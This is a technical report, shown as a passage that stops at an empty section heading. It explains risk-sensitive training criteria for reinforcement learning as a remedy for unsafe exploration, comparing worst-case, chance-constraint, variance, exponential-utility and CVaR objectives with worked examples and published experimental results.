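# Risk-sensitive performance criteria as a remedy for unsafe exploration

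## The 2016 proposal and the research behind it

Risk-sensitive performance criteria are training objectives for reinforcement learning that weigh bad results more heavily than a plain average does. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists them first among six possible approaches to safe exploration, the problem of keeping a learning system from doing serious harm while it learns.

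Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. At each step the learner observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. One run of the task is an episode. The learner's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, and the return is the total reward of one episode. Many formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes the return

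R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Setting γ to 1 gives the plain total.

The return from a fixed policy varies between episodes. To rank policies, a designer has to summarize this variation in one number, usually the expected return, which is the average over possible episodes. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this objective risk-neutral because it ignores the variance. For example, a policy that always returns 50 ranks equally with one that returns 100 in half of its episodes and 0 in the rest.

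A learner starts without knowing where its actions lead, and it can only find out by trying some that do not currently look best. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) describes the trade-off between trying poorly understood actions, which may raise later rewards, and the immediate rewards the learner may give up by doing so. The most common method, ε-greedy exploration, usually takes the action with the best estimated value and otherwise takes a random one. Optimistic exploration tries uncertain actions on the assumption that they may turn out well.

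Learners can need a great deal of exploration. Osband and colleagues studied a chain of N states with a large reward at the far end. A method that does not plan its exploration several steps ahead needs, on average, at least 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes to learn to reach that reward, which is more than a million episodes for a chain of 31 states.

### Irreversible mistakes

Suppose a robot helicopter learns to hover by ε-greedy exploration, taking a random action on one step in ten, and one in a hundred of those actions causes a crash. Each step then carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of crashing, and about 63% of flights planned for 1,000 steps end in a crash. In a simulator, a crash does little harm because the programmer resets the helicopter and starts the next episode. García and Fernández note that a real helicopter cannot recover on its own after crashing. Its environment is not ergodic, meaning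 that there are states from which no policy leads back to the others.

Amodei and colleagues also use the helicopter as an example. In an Atari game, they observe, bad exploration can do only limited harm, such as losing the learner some score. Outside the game, a bad action may destroy the learner, trap it or damage property, and neither random nor optimistic exploration is designed to avoid such actions. They add that exploration that follows a coherent plan over many steps, which Osband and colleagues favour for its speed, could do even more harm than random actions.

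Engineers often avoid the problem by hard-coding a safeguard. The helicopter's software can override the policy whenever the machine comes too close to the ground, and spin the propellers to gain height. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. They doubt that it scales, because a learner that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation can fail in so many ways that nobody is likely to list them all. Yet it often seems possible to tell which actions are dangerous without trying them. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs very little prior knowledge to see that buying a book about them is safer than buying a tiger.

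Risk-sensitive criteria are the first of the six approaches that Amodei and colleagues describe. The others are:

- demonstrations, where an expert's example supplies a starting policy and the learner strays only a limited distance from it;
- simulation, where the learner makes its worst mistakes in a model of the world;
- bounded exploration, where it moves freely inside a region that its designers know to be safe;
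- a trusted policy, which limits the learner to actions from which that policy could still recover;
- human oversight, where a person checks potentially unsafe actions.

These five remedies act directly on exploration, by limiting it, moving it elsewhere or requiring approval for it. A risk-sensitive criterion changes the training objective, so it can affect exploration only indirectly.

### The paragraph on risk-sensitive criteria

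The proposal is five sentences long. Amodei and colleagues first cite work that replaces expected total reward with objectives "better at preventing rare, catastrophic events", and refer readers to García and Fernández for a review. They then list three such objectives, which are optimising worst-case performance, keeping the probability of very bad performance small (a chance constraint), and penalising variance in performance.

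The proposal acknowledges that nobody had yet tested these methods with deep neural networks, the large trainable functions behind most recent progress in the field. Earlier experiments had been small. For example, García and Fernández's survey mentions an algorithm that estimates the whole distribution of returns, and so can serve several risk-sensitive criteria, but it had proved effective only on a toy problem with 14 states.

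Amodei and colleagues thought some of the methods should in principle work with deep networks, citing *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014) as an example. The paper uses a policy-gradient method, in which the learner runs a batch of episodes, estimates how a small change to each parameter of the policy would change the objective, and adjusts the parameters accordingly. A neural network also has adjustable parameters, so the same procedure can in principle train one. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor derived the estimate for an objective other than the expected return, proved that their algorithm converges to a local optimum, and used it to train a policy to play Tetris.

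*Policy gradients beyond expectations: Conditional value-at-risk*, the Tetris paper, optimizes conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes, for example the worst 5%. In the paragraph containing the 2016 proposal, Amodei and colleagues write only of "a risk-sensitive criterion"; the term "conditional value-at-risk" appears in their bibliography, in the Tetris paper's title. CVaR has since become a prominent candidate for that criterion.

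The fourth sentence is about estimating uncertainty, which can be of two kinds. Inherent randomness, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is the variation in results that remains even when the environment is fully known, such as the variation gusts of wind cause in the helicopter's flight. Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, comes from limited data about how the environment works, such as how the helicopter responds to full throttle, and more data reduces it. Amodei and colleagues cite two methods for measuring uncertainty in deep networks and suggest building them into risk-sensitive algorithms.

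Osband and colleagues gave a single network ten output branches, or "heads", each of which estimates the return from every action. The heads start from different random settings. Their estimates tend to agree where the learner has plenty of experience and differ where it has little, so the disagreement serves as a measure of model uncertainty. At the start of each episode, the learner picks one head at random and follows it to the end. On 49 Atari games, this learner reached human performance about 30% faster, on average, than the standard method.

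Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, estimate a network's uncertainty using dropout, a common training technique that randomly switches off units of the network. They keep dropout on after training, run the same input through the network many times and measure how much the outputs vary. In one test, they used networks to extrapolate a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide far beyond the data. The standard network gave an absurd value with full confidence. Their method also gave an absurd value, but with a wide margin of uncertainty.

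In 2016, it was unclear whether such estimates were good enough to rely on. Osband and colleagues tried dropout on a small regression problem and found that its uncertainty shrank almost to zero wherever there was data, even if the data was noisy. They expected this to happen with any large network trained for long enough.

Another difficulty in using these tools for safety is that the research behind them aimed at faster learning. Osband and colleagues rely on at least one head overrating an action that the learner has never taken, so that the learner will try it. Gal and Ghahramani likewise recommend their estimates as a way to learn faster. A cautious learner would have to use the same estimates for the opposite purpose, marking an action down because its consequences are unclear. Osband and colleagues did see this possibility, writing that their learner can "know what it doesn't know"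 and that this could be crucial where a poorly understood action is dangerous.

The last sentence of the paragraph concerns policy updates that are "good with high probability". It cites *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), which presents a method for evaluating a new policy without running it. The method reweights episodes recorded under older policies, so that an episode counts for more if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it. It then uses the reweighted returns to compute a lower bound on the new policy's expected return.

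A few episodes can receive enormous weights, which makes the usual statistical bounds too loose to be useful. Thomas and colleagues tested their bound on mountain car, a standard test problem, using 100,000 recorded episodes with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The reweighted average return was 0.191. Their lower bound, at 95% confidence, was 0.154, while a textbook inequality gave about minus 5.8 million.

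*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), a companion paper by Thomas and colleagues, covers the update itself. The user sets a performance floor and a confidence level, and the algorithm limits the probability of proposing a policy that falls below the floor. This helps prevent deploying a bad policy on too little evidence. But the bound applies to the expected return, so a policy that crashes once in a thousand flights can still pass if the other 999 go well enough. The bound guards against errors in estimating the average but does not limit how bad the returns in the worst episodes can be.

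### How the survey divides the field

García and Fernández sort the literature into two branches. Methods in the first change the optimisation criterion, which is what the learner tries to maximise. Methods in the second keep the usual criterion and change the exploration process, either by using outside knowledge (initial information, demonstrations, a teacher's advice) or by using a measure of risk to guide the choice of actions.

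Within the first branch they distinguish four groups of criteria:

- Worst-case criteria prefer the policy whose worst return is highest. The worst case may range over inherent randomness or over the possible models of an environment that the learner knows imperfectly.
- Risk-sensitive criteria have an adjustable parameter that sets how much the learner gives up in return to lower its risk. Risk here may mean the variance of the return or the probability of ending in an error state.
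- Constrained criteria maximise expected return subject to limits on other quantities.
- A remainder comes mostly from finance, including value-at-risk and the Sharpe ratio.

The survey uses "risk-sensitive" for one group of criteria, while Amodei and colleagues use it for the whole family. A reader who looks up the term in the survey they cite will find variance penalties, but will have to look elsewhere for the other two forms in the 2016 paragraph. This report uses the broad sense from here on.

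| Criterion | Place in Amodei and colleagues | Place in García and Fernández |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case criterion | Main text | Worst-case group |
| Chance constraint | Main text | Constrained group |
| Variance penalty | Main text | Risk-sensitive group |
| CVaR | Title of a cited work | Passing mention under other criteria |

The two branches overlap. For example, one method lets a helicopter or rover visit only states from which it can probably return to the start. Amodei and colleagues list this method under bounded exploration, whereas García and Fernández count it as a constrained criterion.

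The constrained group also covers two different kinds of method. Some constrain the return itself, for instance by capping its variance, while others impose outside requirements. García and Fernández describe a system for the New York State tax department that optimised tax collection under legal, business and resource constraints. Constrained reinforcement learning here means maximising reward while keeping a separate measure of harm below a limit. The learner then receives two signals, whereas all three forms in the 2016 paragraph use only the return.

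### The premises of the proposal

Amodei and colleagues do not explain why a different training objective should make the training itself safer. The inference seems to need three premises.

1. *Harm shows up as low return.* A criterion computed from the return can take account of a crash only if the crash costs the learner reward. Amodei and colleagues in effect assume that it does, because they define safe exploration as a problem that arises even when the designer has written down the correct objective. They treat harm that the objective leaves out, such as a vase that a cleaning robot knocks over because nobody penalised it, as a separate problem called negative side effects.

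2. *The learner can estimate the bad tail before suffering it.* García and Fernández point out that a learner exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label the state as undesirable. With a real helicopter, one visit may be too many. The warning would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from prior knowledge of the kind that separates tigers from books about tigers, or from a measure of model uncertainty that makes the learner wary of what it has not tried.

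3. *A learner trained on the tail will also explore more carefully.* The criterion settles which policy the learner is working towards, but a separate rule such as ε-greedy often decides which actions it tries along the way. García and Fernández do hold that changing the criterion "will also modify the exploration process", although by their own account most methods of this kind aim at a safe policy at the end of training.

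## The criteria defined and compared

Risk-sensitive criteria can rank the same options differently. Suppose a robot helicopter delivers parcels and can take one of three routes. Route A, a shortcut past power lines, yields a return of 10 on 99% of flights and −200 on the 1% that end in a crash. Route B always yields 6. Route C depends on the wind and yields 2 or 13 with equal probability.

| Route | Returns | Expected return | Variance |
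|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 (99%), −200 (1%) | 7.9 | 436.6 |
| B | 6 (always) | 6 | 0 |
| C | 2 (50%), 13 (50%) | 7.5 | 30.25 |

A risk-neutral learner takes route A because its average is 0.4 higher than route C's, even though one flight in a hundred crashes.

Formulas for the alternatives differ in sign from source to source, partly because papers from finance and control engineering often minimise losses rather than maximise returns. García and Fernández use a parameter for which a positive value means caution in their general definition, but a negative value means caution in their formula for exponential utility. In the formulas below, R is the return (higher is better), E is the average, P is probability, and a larger k or β means more caution.

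### The worst case

A worst-case criterion ranks each policy by the lowest return it can produce:

maximise min R, taken over all episodes the policy can produce

The lowest returns of the three routes are −200, 6 and 2, so route B is best under this criterion. García and Fernández trace the criterion in reinforcement learning to Matthias Heger's 1994 work. In Heger's example, one policy averages 311 and another averages 310, leaving aside a later reward that both receive. The first policy's worst result is 44, while the second never gets less than 310, so giving up one point of average return seems worthwhile.

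Heger also proposed a learning algorithm for the criterion, Q̂-learning. Ordinary Q-learning keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each state, and moves the estimate up or down with experience. Heger's version updates it by

Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ · max Q̂(s′, a′) )

where s is the state, a the action, r the reward, s′ the state that follows and a′ any action available there. Because of the outer minimum, the estimate can fall but never rise. A single unlucky result marks an action down for good.

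In 2003 Chris Gaskett tested this algorithm in a cliff world, a simulated landscape with a drop to avoid, where actions had partly random results. According to García and Fernández, the learner was so pessimistic that it never reached the goal, and the pessimism could do more harm than good. Gaskett then tried a compromise that split the weight equally between the best and worst next actions. That learner was about as pessimistic but sometimes reached the goal.

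The criterion is flawed because it ignores probability. It would rank route B above a route that returned 5 on one flight in a million and 10 on all the others. Heger suggested a softer version that excludes returns whose probability is below a chosen level.

A second kind of worst case ranges over environments. The designer lists the environments that might be the real one, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest average in the least favourable of them:

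maximise min E[R], taken over all environments on the list

Petrik (2023), in *Safe RL*, gives the example of a farmer who uses pesticide and has only one episode a year to learn how the pests respond to it. The first kind of worst-case criterion protects the farmer against a season of terrible weather, and the second protects against being wrong about the pests.

The two can favour different routes. Suppose the designer knows only that the crash probability on route A is between 0.5% and 3%. At 3%, route A's expected return is 3.7, so the criterion now favours route C, which averages 7.5. Route C has the higher expected return once the crash probability on route A exceeds about 1.2%.

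### Limits on the probability of disaster

A chance constraint keeps the expected return as the objective but rules out policies that fail too often:

maximise E[R] subject to P(R < c) ≤ δ

The designer chooses the level c that counts as failure and the tolerated probability δ. With c at −100 and δ at 2%, route A is permitted and is chosen because it has the highest average. With δ at 0.5%, route A is excluded and route C is the best of the remaining routes. García and Fernández list the choice of threshold among the main drawbacks of constrained criteria, since a poor threshold is either too permissive or too restrictive.

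The constraint limits how often failures happen, regardless of how severe they are. A variant of route A could return 16 on 99% of flights and −700 on the other 1%. It would meet the same 2% limit, and its average of 8.84 is higher than route A's, so the criterion ranks it higher even though the loss from a crash is three and a half times as large.

Value-at-risk (VaR), a standard measure in finance, reverses the constraint by fixing the probability and finding the return level. The 5% VaR is the highest return that a policy reaches or exceeds in at least 95% of episodes. It is 10 for route A, because 99% of flights achieve that return, 6 for route B and 2 for route C. A designer who maximised VaR would therefore choose route A, however large the loss in a crash. Petrik criticises VaR for ignoring the tail in this way and adds that finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard, meaning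 that no efficient general method is known.

### Variance and exponential utility

The variance penalty comes from Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on choosing investments:

maximise E[R] − k · Var(R)

At a weight k of 0.01, routes A, B and C score 3.5, 6 and 7.2, so route C is best. At 0.1 they score −35.8, 6 and 4.5, so route B is best. Route A is best only if k is below about 0.001.

In some settings, variance is exactly what the designer wants to control. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) recommends it as a criterion for manufacturing, where engineers already think in terms of process variability and like having a single interpretable parameter. A part that comes out too large is as faulty as one that comes out too small, whereas an unusually high return is not a problem.

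The variance penalty lowers a route's score for unusually high returns as well as unusually low ones. For example, a route that returns 6 on 99% of flights and 206 on the other 1% is never worse than route B, which always returns 6, and is sometimes much better. Its average return is 8 and its variance is 396, so at a penalty weight of 0.01 it scores 4.04. Route B scores 6, so the learner would choose route B.

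Variance also can't always distinguish a route that risks catastrophe from one that doesn't. A route that returned about 28.8 or −13 with equal chance would have the same average and variance as route A, so the two would tie at every value of k, even though the worst result is −13 on this route and −200 on route A. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor make the general point that mean–variance criteria underestimate the risk of rare but catastrophic events.

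Exponential utility, which Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced into sequential decision problems in 1972, goes some way towards correcting both faults:

maximise −(1/β) · ln E[exp(−βR)]

The exponential grows very quickly as the return falls, so the worst episodes dominate the average. The logarithm then converts the result back into units of return. For small β the formula is close to E[R] − (β/2) · Var(R), so β = 0.02 corresponds to a variance weight of 0.01. Route C scores 7.2 on both criteria, but route A scores −15.2 under exponential utility and 3.5 under the variance penalty, because the approximation leaves out the terms in which a rare, very large loss counts most. The windfall route scores about 6.5, correctly placing it ahead of route B.

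As β falls towards 0, the criterion approaches the expected return, and as β grows, it approaches the worst case. Values in between are hard to interpret. Petrik points out that the degree of caution depends on the units in which the designer measures rewards. At β = 0.02, route C is the best of the three, but if every return is multiplied by ten, route B becomes the best, even though the routes themselves haven't changed. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* notes that the values can also grow exponentially with the parameter, causing numerical difficulties even in moderate-sized tasks.

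### When the return leaves out the harm

All these criteria are calculated from the return, so they depend on the first premise of the 2016 proposal, that harm shows up as low return. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) built two tasks in which this premise fails to some degree. They were thinking of cases like a chemical plant that may explode, where the return is the plant's yield. They thought it inappropriate to make the return account for an explosion too, for instance when lives are at stake, so they defined risk separately, as the probability of ending up in an error state.

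The first task is a grid of six squares by six. The 11 squares along two edges are error states, and two other squares are goals, one of them close to those edges. Each move has a 0.21 probability of taking the learner in a direction other than the one it chose. The learner receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. Entering an error state ends the episode but carries no penalty.

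The worst-case criterion does not distinguish between policies in this grid, because random slips can lead to an error state under any policy, so the lowest possible return is always 0. Variance fails because it can be the same for a good policy and a bad one. Without discounting, the return is 1 with some probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of p(1 − p). The variance is therefore 0.09 whether a policy reaches a goal 90% of the time or 10% of the time. Geibel and Wysotzki found that a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that heads for the goals.

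This example is weaker than it first looks because the two policies have different expected returns, so a learner that maximised the average return minus a small variance penalty would still head for the goals. That adjustment does not help in the second task.

In that task the learner controls the outflow of a tank in a chemical plant. Its reward depends only on how close the outflow is to an ideal rate of 0.8, not on the tank's level, which must stay between 0.25 and 0.75. A policy that always sets the outflow to 0.8 gets a return of exactly 0, the maximum, in every episode, so its average and worst-case returns are both perfect and its variance is zero. Yet with average inflows the level climbs from 0.4 to 0.74 within four steps, and a slightly larger inflow than usual takes it over the limit. Geibel and Wysotzki ran an existing risk-sensitive algorithm on the task with settings from risk-seeking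 to risk-averse, and found no real difference in what it learned.

Their own method is a form of constrained reinforcement learning, with a second signal that is 1 when an episode ends in an error state and 0 otherwise. In effect, this puts a chance constraint on events in the world instead of on returns. In the grid, where the permitted risk was 13%, the policy with the highest return averaged 0.46 but exceeded the limit from two starting squares. The safest policy averaged 0.442, only slightly less. Performance fell more in the tank, where tightening the permitted risk of a violation from 20% to 10% raised the squared deviation from the ideal outflow from about 0.008 to 0.02.

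A designer could instead penalize the learner for entering an error state. Geibel and Wysotzki show that their weighted objective is equivalent to such a penalty if the learner discounts risk and reward at the same rate. They object that the designer cannot tell from the penalty how likely an error remains.

### Conditional value-at-risk

According to *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (2014), researchers had by then proposed many alternatives to mean–variance criteria, with no clear leader among them. CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of episodes, has since become the common choice. Its general formula is

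CVaR_α(R) = max over z of { z − (1/α) · E[max(z − R, 0)] }

Here z is a trial cut-off, and the second term is the average shortfall below it, multiplied by 1/α. On route A with α at 5%, the best cut-off is 10. The shortfall is 210 on the 1% of flights that crash, or 2.1 averaged over all flights. Dividing by 0.05 gives 42, so the result is 10 − 42 = −32. The worst five flights in a hundred are one crash and four ordinary deliveries, and averaging them directly gives the same answer, (−200 + 4 × 10)/5 = −32.

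A common shortcut is to average all returns at or below the 5% VaR. This works when returns vary continuously, as Tamar, Glassner and Mannor assume, but Petrik warns against it when returns are discrete. On route A, the 5% VaR is 10 and every flight returns 10 or less, so the shortcut averages all flights and gives 7.9, the ordinary expected return.

| Criterion | A | B | C | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
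| Expected return | 7.9 | 6 | 7.5 | A |
| Worst case over episodes | −200 | 6 | 2 | B |
| Probability of a return below −100, limit 2% | 1% | 0 | 0 | A |
| Probability of a return below −100, limit 0.5% | 1% | 0 | 0 | C |
| Variance penalty, k = 0.01 | 3.5 | 6 | 7.2 | C |
| Variance penalty, k = 0.1 | −35.8 | 6 | 4.5 | B |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.02 | −15.2 | 6 | 7.2 | C |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.2 | −177 | 6 | 4.9 | B |
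| CVaR, α = 5% | −32 | 6 | 2 | B |

*Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) introduced the formula for financial losses. It made CVaR much easier to optimise than VaR. VaR can have many local optima, whereas every local optimum of the CVaR formula in the paper's portfolio problem is also global. With a finite sample of scenarios, the problem can often be solved by linear programming. A lower bound on CVaR is also a lower bound on VaR, so it implies a chance constraint. If a policy's 5% CVaR is at least c, the probability of a return below c is at most 5%.

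Rockafellar and Uryasev also show that minimising variance, optimising VaR and optimising CVaR all lead to the same portfolio if returns are normally distributed and the investor requires a minimum average return that is binding. This result doesn't apply to a helicopter that crashes once in a hundred flights, because its returns are far from normally distributed.

CVaR measures only the bad side of the distribution, so unusually high returns never count against a policy. The windfall route has a 5% CVaR of 6, the same as route B. This tie is not quite right, since the windfall route is plainly better. One remedy, which *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) includes among its standard criteria, is a weighted mix of CVaR and the expected return. CVaR equals the expected return at α = 1 and moves smoothly toward the worst case as α approaches 0.

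Theorists add that CVaR is a coherent risk measure. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, by Tamar, Chow and colleagues, lists the four conditions that a coherent measure must meet. First, an option that is at least as good as another in every scenario must never rank as riskier, which the variance penalty violates in the windfall example. Second, doubling every outcome must double the risk, which exponential utility violates. Third, spreading an investment must not increase risk, which VaR violates. Fourth, adding a fixed sum to every outcome must shift the measure by exactly that sum. The expected return and the worst case are also coherent, so coherence rules out some criteria but is not enough to select CVaR.

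### CVaR as protection against a wrong model

A further argument for CVaR links inherent randomness to model uncertainty. Chow, Tamar and colleagues proved in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) that the CVaR of a policy equals its expected return against an adversary who can alter the probabilities to make any episode up to 1/α times as likely. At α = 5%, the limit is 20 times. On route A, the adversary would raise the crash probability from 1% to 20%, for an expected return of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 200 = −32, the same as the 5% CVaR.

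In a task with many steps, the adversary has to spread its budget over the whole episode. It could double the probability of a gust at four successive steps, for a combined factor of 16, but a fifth doubling would bring the factor to 32, above the limit of 20. Chow and colleagues contrast this with older criteria that are very conservative because they allow the worst to happen at every step.

Robustness to model error is probably CVaR's most attractive property for safe exploration, because a learner's model of its environment is always somewhat wrong. A policy with a good 5% CVaR still does well on average if the true probability of a disaster is several times the model's estimate. But CVaR accounts for errors only by multiplying the model's probabilities, by up to twenty at the 5% level. If the model gives a crash a probability of zero, the multiplied probability is still zero, so the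 learner gets no protection against dangers missing from its model.

### Choosing the tail level

The main weakness of CVaR is that the theory does not fix α. Rockafellar and Uryasev mention three customary levels, which correspond to the worst 10%, 5% and 1% of outcomes. Route B has the higher CVaR at all three, but if a crash on route A were less severe and scored −20, route A's CVaR would be 7 at the 10% level, 4 at the 5% level and −20 at the 1% level. Since route B always scores 6, the designer's choice between 10% and 5% would then determine whether the helicopter flies past the power lines. With the original crash score, route A has the higher CVaR once α exceeds about 53%, so a learner with a large enough α would optimise CVaR and still take the dangerous route.

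One way to choose α is to decide how much the adversary can raise the probability of a bad outcome. A designer who thinks the real probability of disaster could be up to ten times the estimate might set α at 10%. The designer still has to guess how far off the estimate could be, but that may be easier to argue about than α itself.

The tail level also limits which failures CVaR can distinguish. If every failure gives the same low return, a policy that fails in more than 5% of episodes has a 5% CVaR equal to that return, and failing more often doesn't change it. This happens in parts of Geibel and Wysotzki's grid. If the three wrong directions are equally likely, a learner that starts beside the error states has at least a 7% chance of entering one on its first move, so every policy, even a good one, has a 5% CVaR of 0 from that square. In the tank task, the policy that ignores the water level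 has a perfect CVaR at every α.

Ideally, a designer could train once and choose the tail level α afterwards. Chow and colleagues believed that their planning algorithm made this possible by computing the optimal policy for every tail level at once. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the algorithm can choose a bad policy. In one of their examples it predicts a CVaR of 100 for an action whose true CVaR is 0, and they found no upper limit on the size of such errors. The equivalence with the adversary still holds, because it concerns the value of a given policy and not the search for the best one. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) uses a small example to show a deeper obstacle. To be optimal for starting levels of 25%, 50% and 75%, a single policy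 of the kind the algorithm looks for would have to take three different actions in the same state at the same remaining risk level. With this method, at least, the designer has to choose α before planning starts.

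## Training deep networks on the worst outcomes

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues knew of no tests of risk-sensitive criteria with deep networks. Researchers have since trained neural networks to optimize CVaR in simulated driving, navigation and medical treatment, and the worst outcomes of the trained policies are often less severe than those of risk-neutral ones. However, the most direct method can fail to learn anything useful, and the main remedies make the learner less cautious during training.

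### Learning from the worst episodes

The policy gradient in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* adjusts the policy using only the worst episodes in each batch. One update works as follows:

1. The learner runs N episodes under its current policy, say 400.
2. It sorts the returns and finds the α-quantile q, which marks off the worst fraction α. At α = 5%, q is the 20th lowest return.
3. It discards the episodes that returned more than q. If all the returns differ, it keeps 20 and discards 380.
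4. It works out how to change the network's parameters so that the actions in the remaining episodes become less likely, giving the most weight to the episodes furthest below q.

The estimated gradient is

∇CVaR_α ≈ (1/αN) · Σᵢ (Rᵢ − q) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

where i runs over the episodes with Rᵢ ≤ q, t runs over the steps of an episode, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. For example, suppose the delivery helicopter takes route A on all 400 flights and crashes on four of them. The 20th lowest return is 10, so each crash has a weight of −200 − 10 = −210 and every other flight has a weight of zero. The whole update comes from four flights.

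In an ordinary policy gradient, a programmer can subtract any constant from the returns without biasing the estimate. For CVaR, the constant has to be q, because changing the policy also changes which episodes count as the worst. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* shows that applying the ordinary gradient to the worst episodes without subtracting q can produce an arbitrarily large error. The correct estimate is still noisy when α is small, because it uses so few episodes.

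### Predicting the whole distribution of returns

Another approach is to train a network to predict the probability of each possible return. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) builds on one such network, C51, which assigns a probability to each of 51 equally spaced values across the range of returns. After every step, the learner discounts the distribution it predicts from the next state, adds the reward it has just received, and trains the network to predict the result. A cautious learner then picks the action whose predicted distribution has the highest CVaR. Every step of every episode contributes to training, so the learner does not have to discard 95% of its data.

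The best action for the CVaR of a whole episode can depend on the rewards the learner has already collected, but the network does not take these into account. Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that such methods can produce a policy that is optimal neither for the CVaR of the whole episode nor for a version of CVaR applied at each step, according to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026). Keramati and colleagues accept this limitation because their policies still achieved a high CVaR in experiments.

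*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) predicts the distribution of a separate cost instead of the return. Its algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, maximises reward while keeping the average cost of the most costly fraction α of episodes below a limit. One network predicts the mean cost and another its variance. The algorithm assumes that costs follow a bell curve, so at α = 10% it estimates this average, the CVaR, as the mean plus about 1.8 standard deviations. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the algorithm increases the weight on cost. Otherwise it reduces the weight.

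They tested it on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazardous areas. Each step in a hazardous area counted as 1 toward a limit of 15 per episode.

| Learner | Average cost | Average cost, worst 10% of episodes | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cost limit | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| Limit on average cost | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 90% | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 50% | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
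| WCSAC, α = 10% | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The learner with a limit on average cost met that limit, but nearly all its cost fell in the worst tenth of its episodes. Those episodes had more than twice the cost of the worst tenth for the learner with no limit. WCSAC at α = 10% reduced the cost of the worst tenth to below 15, but its return was lower.

Caution may not explain the whole improvement. WCSAC at α = 90% is almost risk-neutral and should behave much like the learner with a limit on average cost, yet its cost was less than a third of that learner's and its return was higher. With only three training runs per method, some of the difference could be due to chance.

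The bell curve also describes rare, very large costs poorly. A later version of WCSAC predicts quantiles instead, but *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it exceeded its cost limits. With a limit of 10 at α = 50%, its CVaR cost was 14.3 in one navigation task and 25.8 in a harder one. A different way of approximating CVaR reduced these costs to 9.0 and 13.0.

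### Blindness to success

Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the CVaR policy gradient can get stuck because it discards every good episode. They call this "blindness to success" and demonstrate it in the Guarded Maze, a small navigation task. The learner loses one point per step, up to 32, and gains 16 points for reaching the goal. The short path leads through a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and demands a payment, which is exponentially distributed with a mean of 32. A longer path avoids the guard.

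On the short path, the learner loses an average of 6.4 points per episode to the guard, little enough that this path has the highest expected return. But in the worst 5% of episodes on that path, it loses an average of about 76 points to the guard. By that measure, wandering around until it had lost all 32 points would be better. The long path is better than either, so it has the highest 5% CVaR.

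The CVaR policy gradient did not learn to take the long path. During training, it took that path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but these were never among the worst 20 of 400, so it discarded them all. In most updates, the agent had missed both the guard and the goal in every episode kept, and each returned −32. The quantile q was then also −32, so every Rᵢ − q was zero and the policy did not change.

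Greenberg and colleagues proved that a learner is very unlikely to escape from this trap. Suppose that a fraction β of the current policy's episodes share the same lowest return, and that β is larger than α. The probability of escaping within n updates is at most

n · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

With N = 400, α = 5%, β = 25% and a million updates, this comes to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. Larger batches make escape even less likely, because their worst 5% is more likely to consist entirely of failures. Starting from a policy trained on expected return does not help either, because that policy already prefers the short path.

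Their remedy, CeSoR, makes two changes. It starts with α at 100%, so that the learner uses every episode, and lowers α to the target level over the first 80% of training. It also samples dangerous conditions more often. In the maze, it learns which guard probabilities and payments lead to low returns, oversamples them, and reweights the episodes to correct for the oversampling. The learner settled on the short path with only the gradual change in α, and remained blind to success with only the oversampling. It learned the long path when CeSoR used both.

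Greenberg and colleagues also tested CeSoR on two other tasks:

- **Driving.** A car had to follow an erratic driver, who braked hard in 0.2% of manoeuvres. At α = 1%, CeSoR reduced the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the other methods and avoided the rare accidents that the risk-neutral learner had. The plain CVaR gradient did worse than the risk-neutral learner even on CVaR.
- **Allocating servers.** CeSoR normally used five servers and added more when demand surged. The plain CVaR gradient kept eight running all the time, while the risk-neutral learner normally used four and responded more slowly during surges.

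These results are only limited evidence about deep networks, because the policy in the maze was a linear model and the networks in the other two tasks had a single hidden layer of 32 or 16 units. CeSoR also requires some control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but harder elsewhere.

### Optimism in the service of caution

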